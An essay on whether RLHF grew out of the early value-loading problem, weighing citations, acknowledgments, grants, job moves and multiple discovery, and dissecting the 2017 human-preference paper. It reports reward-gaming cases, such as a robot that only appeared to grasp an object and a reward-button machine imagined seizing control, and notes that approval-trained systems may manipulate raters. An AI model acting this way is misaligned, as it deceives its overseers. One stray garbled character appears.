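# Does RLHF descend from the early value-loading problem? The evidence from citations, careers and grants

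## RLHF, the value-loading problem and the rival accounts of where RLHF came from

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. People compare the outputs, a second program learns to predict their judgments, and further training pushes the system toward outputs that the program scores highly. OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way. Nathan Lambert, who wrote the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), calls it a crucial tool for building the latest systems at scale.

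Writers disagree about where RLHF came from. Some trace it to a small group of people who worried, from about 2000 onward, about how to give a very capable machine human values. Others trace it to ordinary machine-learning research, where people had been rewarding programs by hand for years without that worry.

### How RLHF works

In February 2025, Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and printed both answers. In one poem the goldfish swims around her small bowl dreaming of a vast world, and in the other the fish looks forward to fresh flakes and perhaps a castle. Unlike a question about who is president, this request has no right answer, and nobody can write a formula for a good goldfish poem. Most people can still say which of the two they like better, and RLHF uses such choices as training data.

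A company collects a great many such choices, usually from paid raters. It then trains a reward model, typically a copy of the language model with its final layers changed so that it puts out a single number instead of the next word. Training adjusts the reward model until the answers people chose tend to get higher numbers than the answers they rejected. The link between numbers and choices comes from a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, in which the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores, r_A and r_B:

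P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If A and B have equal scores, A has a 50% chance of being preferred. The chance is about 73% if A scores one point higher and about 95% if it scores three points higher. Training minimizes the loss, log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen)), which shrinks as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected one's. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) reverse the two scores in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, which must be a mistake, since it would train the model to favor the answers people disliked.

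The next step is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person has to read these new answers, so a limited number of human choices can guide a very large amount of training. But the reward model is only a rough substitute for the raters. In the work Lambert and colleagues reviewed, reward models agreed with people roughly 60 to 75% of the time.

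### The value-loading problem

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom used "value-loading problem" to mean the problem of getting human values into an AI system as its goals. The usual illustration is King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. TIME's introduction to an interview with the RLHF researcher Paul Christiano retells a machine version, in which people tell an AI system to maximize a factory's output of paper clips and it turns every atom on earth, including those in human bodies, into paper clips.

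Early writers on the problem thought that wording the goal more carefully would not help much. People care about a great many things, and a machine has no reason to protect any that its goal omits. A weak machine with an incomplete goal may do little damage, but a very capable one will sacrifice whatever the goal omits to achieve even slightly more of what it includes. A programmer cannot solve this by writing "make people happy", because a computer needs a definition of happiness that reduces to arithmetic and memory addresses, and philosophers have not managed to define it even in ordinary prose.

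Value learning seemed to offer a solution to the value-loading problem. Programmers would write a procedure for the machine to infer what people value from evidence, such as what they do and say. The approach is appealing because programmers need to know how to recognize evidence of those values, but don't need to know the values in advance.

But the same circle distrusted the simple versions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the subject, imagined a system that learns "happiness" from labeled pictures of smiling and frowning people. Even after a million examples, it might count a molecule-sized smiley face as a happy person and fill the galaxy with them. He also argued that a reward button, which a person presses whenever the machine behaves well, would work only until the machine could outwit the person and try to take the button. Both schemes look a lot like RLHF. Anyone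 who derives RLHF from the value-loading problem therefore has to explain why at least one of the people who posed the problem used this kind of training as an example of what would go wrong.

It is also unclear how far RLHF solves the value-loading problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the matter as debated, because a system trained on human approval may learn to manipulate the person who gives it or to exploit that person's mistakes. TIME's introduction therefore overstates the case when it says that researchers in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as their creators intend, no longer worry about Midas because a machine can now learn hard-to-state goals from human rankings.

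Four organizations recur in this history. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It worked mostly on theory and took its present name in 2013. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, and the university closed it in 2024. DeepMind began in London in 2010 as a company aiming at general artificial intelligence, and Google bought it in 2014. OpenAI started in San Francisco in December 2015 as a nonprofit with much the same aim. Much of the early writing on value loading came from MIRI and FHI, while researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind together wrote the 2017 paper that established RLHF in its modern form.

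### Who holds which account

Scott Alexander, a blogger close to the alignment field, credits that field with RLHF. Alexander (2023), in *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism*, lists "Developed RLHF" among the achievements of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good, and which came to see AI as a major danger. He justifies this in a footnote, saying that OpenAI's safety team wrote the original paper (he leaves out the DeepMind co-authors) and that at least two of its six authors, including Christiano, called themselves effective altruists. He adds that the first feedback came from volunteers whom Christiano found among effective altruists and rationalists, the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing.

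All of this concerns who did the work, and it could be true even if Christiano and the other authors had taken the whole technique from a robotics textbook. The footnote also contains nothing about MIRI, FHI or value loading, and Alexander admits to conflating effective altruism, rationalism and worry about AI. Linking the footnote to the value-loading problem requires a further claim, that these people wanted to train machines on human judgment *because of* what the early writers had argued. That may well be true, but it needs separate evidence.

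Kaufmann and colleagues begin their history of RLHF within reinforcement learning, where learning from human feedback has long been a subfield. They cite work from 2001 in which people rewarded a program directly, and TAMER, a 2009 system by Bradley Knox and Peter Stone that treats a trainer's feedback as an estimate of how good an action is in the long run. They trace modern RLHF to preference-based reinforcement learning, which trains agents from comparisons of behavior instead of numerical rewards. Two groups of researchers introduced it independently in 2011. The name "RLHF" appeared about a decade later, and the 2017 paper used the older term.

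This is a good case about technique, but its starting date depends heavily on how RLHF is defined. Kaufmann and colleagues apply the term broadly, to any approach in which human feedback defines the goal of a reinforcement learner, and they count pairwise comparisons, corrections and plain language as feedback. Under that definition, RLHF's ancestors include anyone who ever rewarded a program by hand. If RLHF requires comparisons, a reward model and modern neural networks, its history hardly starts before 2017. Two people who agree on every event can therefore date the start of RLHF fifteen years apart. Kaufmann and colleagues also include the alignment field in their account, giving safety as one reason for learning goals from people and mentioning a related proposal that Christiano made in 2016.

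Lambert, Gilbert and Zick trace RLHF much further back and to more fields, calling it the culmination of several distinct domains. Their history begins in 1662 with the *Port-Royal Logic*, a French textbook containing the advice to weigh a good or an evil by its probability. It continues with Jeremy Bentham's attempt to measure pleasure and pain, and with John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem of the 1940s, which shows when a person's preferences can be written as a single number to maximize. A separate strand comes from control theory, the engineering of systems that steer themselves toward a target. Richard Bellman's equation of 1957 came from this field and gives the value of a situation based on the values of the situations that can follow it. Reinforcement learning still depends on this equation. The word "reward" came from psychologists' experiments on animals.

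In his textbook, Lambert condenses this to three areas: the study of preferences in philosophy, economics and related fields; control theory and reinforcement learning; and modern deep learning.

Lambert and colleagues traced this lineage to expose assumptions that engineers had inherited without noticing, such as the idea that one number can stand for what many different people want. Whether anyone at OpenAI had read Bentham doesn't matter for that purpose, but it matters a good deal for a claim about influence, since an idea can be a logical ancestor of RLHF without having prompted anyone to build it.

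Lambert and colleagues do give the alignment field a place in their history, tracing the use of RLHF on language models to a 2018 DeepMind paper on alignment. They cite MIRI's work as a complication, through a 2015 paper about AI systems that accept correction. They also remark that the RLHF literature rarely mentions inverse reinforcement learning, the technique of inferring a goal from someone's behavior. That is a little surprising if RLHF descends from value learning, because inferring goals from behavior is very close to what value learning was supposed to be. They attribute the gap to the engineering path that led to a stable version of RLHF.

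### What turns on the answer

Alexander was defending effective altruism at a bad time for its reputation, and inventing the key technique behind ChatGPT is a major achievement to claim for it. But ChatGPT was also a commercial product, and many alignment researchers had hoped to make AI safer faster than they made it more powerful. In his retrospective *What just happened?*, former OpenAI researcher Richard Ngo (2026) argues that people can no longer assume alignment research is robustly good for the world. In the discussion of the essay, he adds that the field has mostly pushed the world in the opposite direction from the one it planned.

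RLHF is an obvious example in that argument. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defends his work on it from 2017 to 2020 against people who thought the work had done net harm. In the comments, Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, guessed that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable, and attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. Part of Christiano's defense is that other people would have developed RLHF anyway. That would reduce the alignment field's credit for RLHF as much as its blame, because the field could claim only to have brought the technique sooner and perhaps in a better form. Christiano accepts this and replies that doing things sooner matters a lot.

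The question also matters to funders. If a few papers on value loading led to the training method behind ChatGPT, then cheap, abstract theory once had an enormous practical effect, good or bad. If they didn't, such theory needs another defense. Commenters on Ngo's retrospective were still arguing in 2026 about agent foundations, MIRI's mathematical study of ideal reasoners. One early contributor called it an extremely fun field of math and philosophy without much connection to the AI systems now in development. Ngo thinks it deserved more support, but for reasons unrelated to RLHF. He argues that theories as simple as Newton's or Darwin's look impossible until somebody finds them.

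### Motive, method and adoption

A fair part of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions. Influence on *motive* is about why somebody did the work. Influence on *method* is about where the comparisons, the formula that turns them into scores, and the learning algorithm came from. Influence on *adoption* is about who built RLHF into working systems and spread it.

Alexander's footnote is mainly evidence about adoption, though it implies a motive. Kaufmann and colleagues write about method. Lambert and colleagues try to show both motive and method in one timeline, where plain lines mark the continuous development of a technology and arrows mark motivations and conceptual links. Christiano made a similar distinction in the TIME interview, describing two threads that preceded the OpenAI work. He said he had been thinking about alignment for a long time, and RLHF stood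 out as a natural early step. Separately, he said, researchers, especially in robotics, had been learning reward functions for tasks that are hard to specify, normally in much simpler settings. If his account is accurate, his motive came from the alignment field and at least some of the method came from robotics.

The questions overlap because a motive can shape the choice of method. Someone worried about machines more capable than people has a reason to prefer comparisons to demonstrations, since people can often judge a performance they could not give. But a roboticist who wants a simulated robot to do a backflip has the same reason. So the use of comparisons in RLHF is, by itself, weak evidence about which of the two worries led to it.

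## What citations, acknowledgments, grants and job moves can show about influence

If the technique itself can't settle where RLHF came from, the evidence has to come from whom researchers cited and thanked, who funded them and where they worked. Any of these links can exist without influence or be missing even when the influence was large. Researchers who study science have measured both errors for citations and have learned a good deal about job moves, but they know much less about acknowledgments and grants.

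### Citations

Many of the influences on a paper never appear in its reference list. For *Quantitative measures of communication in science* (1986), the biologists Michael and Barbara MacRoberts took 15 random papers on the history of genetics, a subject they knew well, and worked out what each one must have drawn on. By their count, covering those influences would have taken at least 719 references. The papers contained 216, or 30%. The most complete paper covered 64% of its influences, and one had no references.

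The figure of 719 depends on two readers' judgment of what influenced each paper, and stricter readers would surely have counted fewer influences. But even if half of the uncited influences were excluded as trivial, the papers would still have cited less than half of all those that remained.

Missing references are easier to count when experts tie a phrase to one founding work. Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023), in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, searched the full text of physics papers for such phrases, including "quantum discord", and counted the papers that used one without citing the founding work. On average, they found 0.98 hidden citations for every explicit one. For the 1981 paper that introduced cosmological inflation, hidden citations outnumber explicit ones 8.8 to 1, though they call their figures for single papers provisional. The sociologist Robert Merton used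 the term "obliteration by incorporation" for what happens when an idea becomes so familiar that people stop crediting its source.

Hidden citations can't explain every missing citation. They occur mostly with ideas that everyone in a field already knows, and the phrase itself still appears in the text. Value loading was never that familiar to machine-learning researchers. If a paper neither cites the idea nor names it, any claim that it owes a debt to value loading needs other evidence. It does make sense to check the reference lists of the works a paper cites, because around 60% of the hidden citations that Meng and colleagues examined closely were in papers that cited another work that cited the founding paper.

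A paper can also cite work that made no difference to it. In *Status drives how we cite*, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020) asked researchers how much two references in their own 2015 papers had influenced the research. The 9,380 respondents rated 17,154 references, and about 54% of these got one of the two lowest ratings. The lowest rating meant that the paper would have been very similar without the reference, and the second lowest meant that the reference had affected a small part of the paper, such as a sentence or two in the discussion.

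The top two ratings are more relevant to RLHF. A five meant that the reference had motivated the entire project, and a four meant that it had shaped a core part, such as the choice of theory or method. This is close to the difference between influence on motive and influence on method, but the survey put both on one scale, which treats motivating a project as a greater degree of the same influence as supplying a technique.

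The survey suggests that highly cited works are more likely to influence the work that cites them, contrary to the common suspicion that authors cite famous works for show. A reference with a single citation had a 6.2% chance of being rated a four or a five for influence, compared with 15.6% for one with 1,000 citations and 20.6% for one with 10,000. Some of this difference may come from authors flattering themselves about their sources, but they also reported finding the famous works earlier and reading them more closely. Even so, about four in five references to a very famous work had no major influence. Authors had found only 58% of all their references before the project began or in its early stages, so the rest came too late to have prompted the work.

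Researchers sometimes cite papers for strategic reasons. In *A Probe into Causes of Non-citation Based on Survey Data* (2015), 11% of 198 respondents admitted to copying references from other papers without reading the works cited, about 10% cited people who review for journals they hoped to publish in, and 26% cited colleagues to stay on good terms. The survey counted people who ever do these things, not how often they do them, so the figures probably make the problem look worse than it is. *What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (2019), a review of such research, includes a study of 32 French chemists in which only 20 of 1,410 references were purely social.

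Careless and strategic references may well average out over thousands of papers, as defenders of citation counts argue, but the evidence on the descent of RLHF comes from a few dozen papers at most. In a set that small, one reference added to please a reviewer could account for the whole finding. The sentence around a reference therefore matters more than the number of references. A work that appears in a list of seven after "AI safety is a growing concern" has a much weaker claim to influence than one whose equation the citing paper reuses.

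### Acknowledgments and grants

Acknowledgments can show influence that reference lists miss. *Quantifying the Impact of Biobanks and Cohort Studies* (2024) counts papers that name a biobank (a store of biological samples and health data) in the title, abstract or acknowledgments without citing the article that describes it. With those papers included, a biobank's reach is on average 13 times its citation count. Biobanks are an easy case, though, because a study either used their data or didn't.

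An acknowledgment for comments is much harder to interpret. In *Recruiting for Ideas*, a working paper on what firms gain by hiring inventors, Singh and Agrawal (2010) thank 16 people for their comments, along with two anonymous referees and seminar audiences at two institutions. Any of the 16 might have fixed a serious flaw in the argument or corrected a typo. The list shows that they had contact with the project, and the word "comments" suggests that for most of them this came after there was something to comment on. That is late to influence why the work was done, but it may be early enough to influence the method, if a reader of the first draft proposed a better experiment.

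Grant records give a date and a sum of money, but they don't show whether the grant changed the recipient's research. Funders pick people who are already doing the kind of work they want to support, and applicants learn to describe their existing plans in the funder's language. A roboticist who has trained machines from human ratings for five years can apply for AI-safety money by adding a paragraph about safety, and a historian who finds the grant ten years later may wrongly credit the safety field with the work.

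Comparing what an applicant published before and after an award can help show whether the grant influenced the research. If the topic, method and collaborators stayed the same, the grant probably let the applicant do more of the work, or do it sooner, but didn't supply the idea. The grant also can't have caused a change of direction that came before the application. Even without the grant, another funder might have paid for the same work, and a list of successful grants can't show whether that would have happened.

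### Job moves

People carry ideas when they change employers, and Singh and Agrawal tried to measure how far those ideas spread. They followed inventors who changed firms and counted how often the new firm's patents cited the inventor's earlier ones.

Hiring firms cited an inventor's old patents more than similar patents even before the inventor arrived, presumably because firms recruit people whose work they find useful. A simple count of citations after the move would therefore have overstated its effect. Singh and Agrawal instead matched each old patent with a comparable one whose inventor had not moved to the firm, and compared how much the firm's citations to each rose after the move. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any lead that was there from the start, but not the effect of a change of plans at the hiring firm that would have raised the citations anyway.

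By this measure, the firms' use of a recruit's earlier inventions rose by about 202%, or 219% in the journal version (Singh and Agrawal, 2011). The percentage is large because the starting rate was tiny. In the working paper, the rate rose from 0.0140 citations per patent per year to 0.0396, or roughly from one citation every 71 years to one every 25.

Almost half of the increase came from recruits building on their own old inventions. Colleagues who had not collaborated with the recruits accounted for only a third. Singh and Agrawal had expected the recruits' share to shrink as colleagues absorbed the ideas, but it stayed fairly steady for years.

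The pattern is still a good warning for the history of RLHF, although patents differ from research papers and patent examiners add many of the citations themselves. If a researcher leaves a safety institute for a large laboratory and keeps writing about safety there, this is mostly evidence that the researcher kept the same interests. A stronger case for influence would need colleagues with no earlier tie to the institute to start using its ideas, at a laboratory that wasn't already interested in them. If the laboratory hired the researcher *because* it had taken up the problem, the influence must have come before the move, by some other route.

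### The same discovery, made twice

An idea that resembles an earlier one may have arisen independently, though people often take the resemblance as evidence of influence. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, argued that independent researchers often make the same discovery, and that the history of science has thousands of examples, which he called "multiples". He argued that once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough people are paying attention to a problem, its solution becomes virtually inevitable.

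Merton had gone further in 1961. In a passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he called discoveries that only one person made "the residual cases, requiring special explanation" and proposed that all discoveries are multiples in principle, even those that look like one person's work. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries unpublished, so other people had to make them again. If Merton was right, it would be unsurprising for groups that never spoke to make similar proposals for teaching a machine from human judgments.

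The哲words "in principle" make the hypothesis very hard to refute, because a discovery with a single known author can always be a multiple that nobody else got round to. Merton was more careful when writing about research funding. He wrote that the inevitability holds only under conditions nobody has identified well, because historians know who solved a problem and usually don't know how many others tried and failed. If funders support only one or two groups, the discovery may become "anything but inevitable", at least for a while. The claim that somebody would have done it anyway is therefore incomplete without an estimate of how many years it would have taken and some idea of who else was trying.

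Critics have also doubted that the multiples are really the same discovery. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 of them in 1922, and the innovation researcher Michaël Bikard recounts in INSEAD Knowledge that critics heavily attacked the list for being vague about what counts as the same idea. The objection is serious because almost any two inventions match if they are described loosely enough. For example, the number of independent inventors drops from dozens to very few when the invention is described as "fitting a neural network to people's choices between short video clips" instead of "learning from human feedback."

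Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tried to get around the problem with citation data. Merton had 264 cases and the largest later collection had 1,434, after a decade of searching by hand. Li and colleagues used the disruption index, which sorts later papers into three groups: those that cite a given paper but not its references (N_i), those that cite both (N_j), and those that cite only the references (N_k). The index is

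D = (N_i − N_j) / (N_i + N_j + N_k)

The disruption index, D, approaches 1 when a paper replaces the work it built on, and falls below zero when most people who cite the paper also cite the older work. Li and colleagues took 12,564 well-cited papers with a D above 0.2 and grouped those that had displaced the same most-cited reference. They counted the papers in each group as multiples and concluded that breakthroughs come in multiples, as Merton had claimed.

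But two papers can displace the same predecessor without containing the same idea. Li and colleagues pair Alan Turing's 1937 paper with one that Alonzo Church published in 1936, since both reworked a result by Kurt Gödel. Turing used an imaginary machine, and Church used a system of symbols called the lambda calculus. The two methods are equivalent for many purposes, but someone tracing the modern computer's origins would care a lot about which paper its designers had read.

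Their other main example, the double helix, has a worse problem because it is a notorious case of contact. They treat Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling as having proposed the structure independently of James Watson and Francis Crick, but Watson had seen one of Franklin's X-ray photographs, and Crick had read a report containing her measurements.

The index may also be poorly suited to this purpose. According to *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025), one missing citation can swing it from −1 to 1, and it can hide simultaneous discoveries. If one of two papers reporting the same discovery cites the other, later papers that cite both will seem to be citing a paper together with its source, which lowers the score.

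Merton modeled multiple discoveries with a Poisson distribution, which describes unrelated rare events. Li and colleagues found that the real data, including Merton's own 264 cases, contain far too many large clusters to fit that distribution. They still read this as support for inevitability. The finding bears on descent because it also fits another explanation, in which the discoverers had read the same papers and heard the same talks, and so were less independent than the word "multiple" implies.

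Bikard's way of finding twin papers is more convincing because it relies on the judgment of people in the field. When later authors keep citing the same two papers together in one parenthesis, he takes this as a sign that both contain the same idea. Matt Clancy reports in *How common is independent discovery?* that this method found 10,927 pairs in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. The paired papers have similar wording, came out close together, and often appear back to back in the same journal issue. Clancy adds that it is hard to estimate from these pairs how common independent discovery is.

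Bikard compares simultaneous discoveries to human twins because, if two papers contain the same idea, any difference in what happens to them must come from their surroundings. In *The Location of Academic Institutions and Knowledge Flow to Industry*, Bikard and Marx use such pairs to show that corporate inventors tend to overlook academic work done far from where companies in that field do their research. In *Revisiting the Entrepreneurial Commercialization of Academic Science*, Marx and Hsu (2022) use them to study which academic discoveries turn into businesses.

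The finding about location complicates any argument from citations. If two groups have the same idea and a company cites only the nearby one, the citation may accurately reflect where the company's researchers learned of it. But that doesn't show the nearby group was necessary, because the company might have learned the same thing from the distant group a little later.

### Six tests

Six tests help to tell descent from resemblance.

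1. Order in time. The supposed source has to predate the choice it supposedly shaped. The date that matters is when the authors made the choice, which may be a year or more before they published.

2. Known contact. The later authors need to have had some way of learning the idea, such as a shared office, a workshop, an email or a book that one of them reviewed. Contact makes influence possible and does little more, since in a small field nearly everyone has met.

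3. Shared detail too specific for chance. Scholars who work out which manuscript a medieval scribe copied look for shared mistakes, because two scribes can easily both get a word right but will rarely make the same odd slip. The equivalent in machine learning is a peculiar design choice, an unexplained constant or a reused piece of code. The Bradley–Terry formula is no help here, since any statistician might reach for it.

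4. Testimony, and when people gave it. Authors can reveal a motive that no reference list contains, but credit distorts memory. Merton had a rule of thumb that when a biography declares a scientist indifferent to priority, he will probably be fighting over it a few pages later. One book quotes a colleague's praise of the surgeon William Halsted for exactly this indifference, and some twenty pages on comes a letter in which Halsted claims to have anticipated a rival "by about six years (or five)". Testimony about RLHF is worth most if it dates from before late 2022, when ChatGPT made the credit valuable and also gave some people a reason to disown it.

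5. Independent arrival. If people without contact reached the same idea, resemblance alone is poor evidence of descent. It doesn't rule descent out, because one person can learn an idea from a colleague while a stranger works it out alone.

6. The counterfactual. What would probably have happened without the paper, person or grant? The useful answer is usually a delay. A line of descent can be perfectly real and still have made little difference, if somebody else was six months behind.

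### A worked example with invented numbers

One way to combine several traces is to start with the odds that a claim is true and multiply them by how much likelier each trace is if the claim is true than if it is false:

odds after = odds before × P(trace if true) / P(trace if false)

The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose paper B resembles an earlier paper A, and someone claims that B's method came from A. Before anyone reads B, the odds that the claim is true are 1 to 4, a 20% chance.

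B's introduction cites A as a reason the problem matters. If 60% of authors who borrowed the method from A would include such a citation, and 30% of authors who got it elsewhere would too because A is convenient to cite, the likelihood ratio is 2. The odds of borrowing rise from 1:4 to 1:2, and the probability from 20% to 33%.

Now suppose that B has no such citation, but its methods section contains the words "we follow this method" and a reference to A. Perhaps 40% of borrowers would write that, and 1% of everybody else, out of politeness or confusion. Ignoring the small effect of the missing citation, the likelihood ratio is 40, which raises the odds that B borrowed from A from 1:4 to 10:1, or a 91% chance.

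The absence of that sentence would be much weaker evidence. It is missing from 60% of the borrowers' papers and 99% of the others, so its absence lowers the chance only from 20% to about 13%. For a claim about *motive*, the citation in the introduction would deserve more weight than it gets here, though probably a ratio far below 40, because authors use introductions to justify work they have already decided to do.

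Multiplying the likelihood ratios badly overstates the evidence when traces share a cause. Suppose four traces link B to the people around A: a citation, an acknowledgment, a grant and a job move. Each, taken alone, is three times as likely if B's authors borrowed the method as if they didn't. Multiplying gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81, which raises the odds of borrowing from 1:4 to about 20:1, an apparent probability of 95%.

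But suppose all four traces exist because one of B's authors belongs to A's social circle. Say that 90% of borrowers and 30% of non-borrowers belong to that circle. Members have an 80% chance of leaving each trace, whether or not they borrowed, and outsiders leave none. Each trace then appears for 72% of borrowers and 24% of non-borrowers, a ratio of 3. All four appear together for 0.9 × 0.8⁴, or 37%, of borrowers, and for 0.3 × 0.8⁴, or 12%, of non-borrowers. The ratio for the whole set is still 3, and the chance that B borrowed from A is 43%.

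Once one trace has shown that an author belonged to the early alignment field, the other three add nothing. The field was small, and its members read each other's drafts, went to the same workshops and applied to the same funders. Collecting more links between the field and RLHF would therefore do little to strengthen the case for influence. A single statement such as "we follow this method" would still raise the odds from 3:4 to 30:1 that the method was borrowed, provided that members who hadn't borrowed it were no more likely than anyone else to make that statement.

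## The 2017 paper that established the method, traced component by component

In June 2017, six researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind described a way to train a program on people's choices between short video clips. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier work for almost every part of the method. It is therefore a good source on the method's origins but a weaker one on the researchers' motives, which a technical paper leaves little room to explain.

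### How the method works

The program in training, called the agent, either moved a simulated robot or played an Atari video game. Normally the simulator or game supplies a reward, such as points. The researchers hid that reward from the agent, and even blacked out the score on the Atari screen, so that human choices were its only guide to the goal. A neural network, the reward model, learned to predict those choices and supplied the reward instead. Three processes ran side by side:

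1. The agent acted, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to collect as much predicted reward as possible.
2. The software picked pairs of clips from the agent's behavior, each one to two seconds long, and showed them to a person. The person chose the better clip, called a tie, or answered "can't tell", in which case the software threw the pair away.
3. The reward model trained on the choices collected so far and passed its updated predictions to the agent.

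People judged whole clips, but the agent needed a reward at every moment. The reward model therefore scored each step of a clip separately and added the scores up. If r(o, a) is the predicted reward for taking action a after observing o, then the total for clip 1 is R₁ = Σ r(o, a) over all its steps, and R₂ is the same sum for clip 2. The predicted chance that a person prefers clip 1 is

P(1 preferred to 2) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

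This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with clip totals as the scores. The loss for one comparison, known as the cross-entropy, is

loss = −[m₁ log P(1 preferred to 2) + m₂ log P(2 preferred to 1)]

If the person chose clip 1, m₁ is 1 and m₂ is 0. These values are swapped if the person chose clip 2, and both are ½ for a tie. Training minimizes the sum of this loss over all comparisons.

An Atari clip had 25 steps. Suppose the reward model gives each step of one clip 0.08 and each step of the other 0.04. The totals are 2 and 1, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a person will pick the first clip. The loss is 0.31 if the person does so, 1.31 if the person picks the second clip, and 0.81 if the person calls it a tie. One choice can't show which moment of a clip decided it, but similar moments turn up in many clips, so over hundreds of comparisons the model can learn which ones the winning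 clips share.

Christiano and colleagues made some practical changes to this scheme. They assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted chance never exceeds 95%, however far apart the totals are. They usually trained three reward models on different random samples of the comparisons and averaged the results. To choose what to show people next, the software generated ten times as many pairs as it needed and kept those on which the models disagreed most.

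### What the experiments found

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the real reward. Agents trained with 1,400 computer-generated comparisons, which always favored the clip with more real reward, did slightly better than those trained on the reward itself. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward gave credit for behavior that usually leads to success, which made the task easier to learn.

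Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, each with 5,500 human comparisons. In the racing game Enduro, human feedback beat a standard algorithm that had the real score, because raters rewarded any progress toward passing another car. In Qbert, the agent never learned to beat the first level from human feedback. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) said more bluntly in *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the work, that the system failed to work at all in Qbert and Breakout.

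The best-known result is a backflip, for which no ready-made reward function existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour to make. In that time, the agent went through about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, but the flip it produced was much less elegant.

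These results were less certain than the summary figures suggest. Each result with real human feedback came from a single run, while the comparison results were averages of three or five runs. The paper highlights its use of feedback from non-experts. Contractors supplied most of the feedback, but an author gave it for two of the eight robot tasks, and the authors trained the backflip themselves.

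The saving in human time is more convincing. People judged less than 1% of what the agents did, and Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labor at the US minimum wage. With the two costs that close, making the feedback even cheaper would hardly have mattered.

Two of the failures resemble what the early writers on value loading feared. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies. In another experiment, described in OpenAI's announcement, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to help raters judge depth.

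### Where each part came from

The approach was to ask a person for comparisons, learn from them what the person wants, and train the agent to provide it. Christiano and colleagues write that their algorithm "follows the same basic approach" as two papers by Riad Akrour and co-authors, from 2012 and 2014. Akrour's group had worked on much smaller problems, with at most four degrees of freedom, and could assume that the reward was a weighted sum of features chosen by a programmer. The 2017 tasks involved robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and games with no such features, so Christiano's group needed neural networks and different learning algorithms.

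Akrour's group also asked people to compare entire performances. The idea of comparing short clips came from a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli, which Christiano and colleagues say they followed closely in collecting feedback. Wilson's group had tested the idea only with simulated answers and assumed that the software could restart the agent from any chosen situation. The 2017 group dropped that assumption, so their raters generally had to compare clips that began in different situations. Using clips, the 2017 group collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group, with less than ten times the human effort.

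The formula and its loss came from outside machine learning. In the published version, Christiano and colleagues cite Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper and a choice rule that the psychologists Duncan Luce and Roger Shepard developed in the 1950s. In the preprint, they also compare the reward to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one will beat the other. The formula was too standard for its use to show descent from any particular earlier work.

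The 2017 paper cites a 2014 robotics paper by Christian Daniel and co-authors as having a similar method for choosing which clips to show. This borrowing was the least successful. In the 2017 paper's tests, picking the clips with the most disagreement sometimes did worse than picking at random.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" trained its agents with recent algorithms, mostly from researchers connected to the two labs behind the paper, OpenAI and DeepMind. It used A2C, a variant of a method that DeepMind had published in 2016, for Atari, and trust region policy optimization, which John Schulman and colleagues at Berkeley had published in 2015, for the robots. Schulman helped to found OpenAI that same year. The algorithms had to cope with a reward that kept changing as the reward model learned, and the paper cited a 2016 paper on imitating experts as evidence that policy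 gradient methods could do so.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* cites no source for several of its smaller choices, such as the 10% error rate or holding back a fraction 1/e of the data (about 37%) to check each reward model. It says that early experiments showed these choices to be helpful. Such unusual details help in tracing what later researchers took from the 2017 paper, but not in tracing what the paper took from earlier work.

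"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" points to preference-based reinforcement learning and deep learning as the sources of its method. Its statement that it closely followed Wilson's group is strong evidence of borrowing. The wording "follows the same basic approach" is weaker evidence, since someone could write that about a paper found after the experiments were over, just to say that the two methods are alike.

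An earlier paper makes it less likely that Jan Leike, at least, discovered this literature late. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that incur a penalty each time they see their reward. Leike and his three co-authors had already presented the work at a workshop in 2016. It discusses Daniel's 2014 paper and TAMER, and cites a survey of preference-based reinforcement learning. So at least one of the six people who wrote the 2017 paper had worked with this literature months before that paper came out. That doesn't show who designed the algorithm, or whether Christiano had read the same papers when he began.

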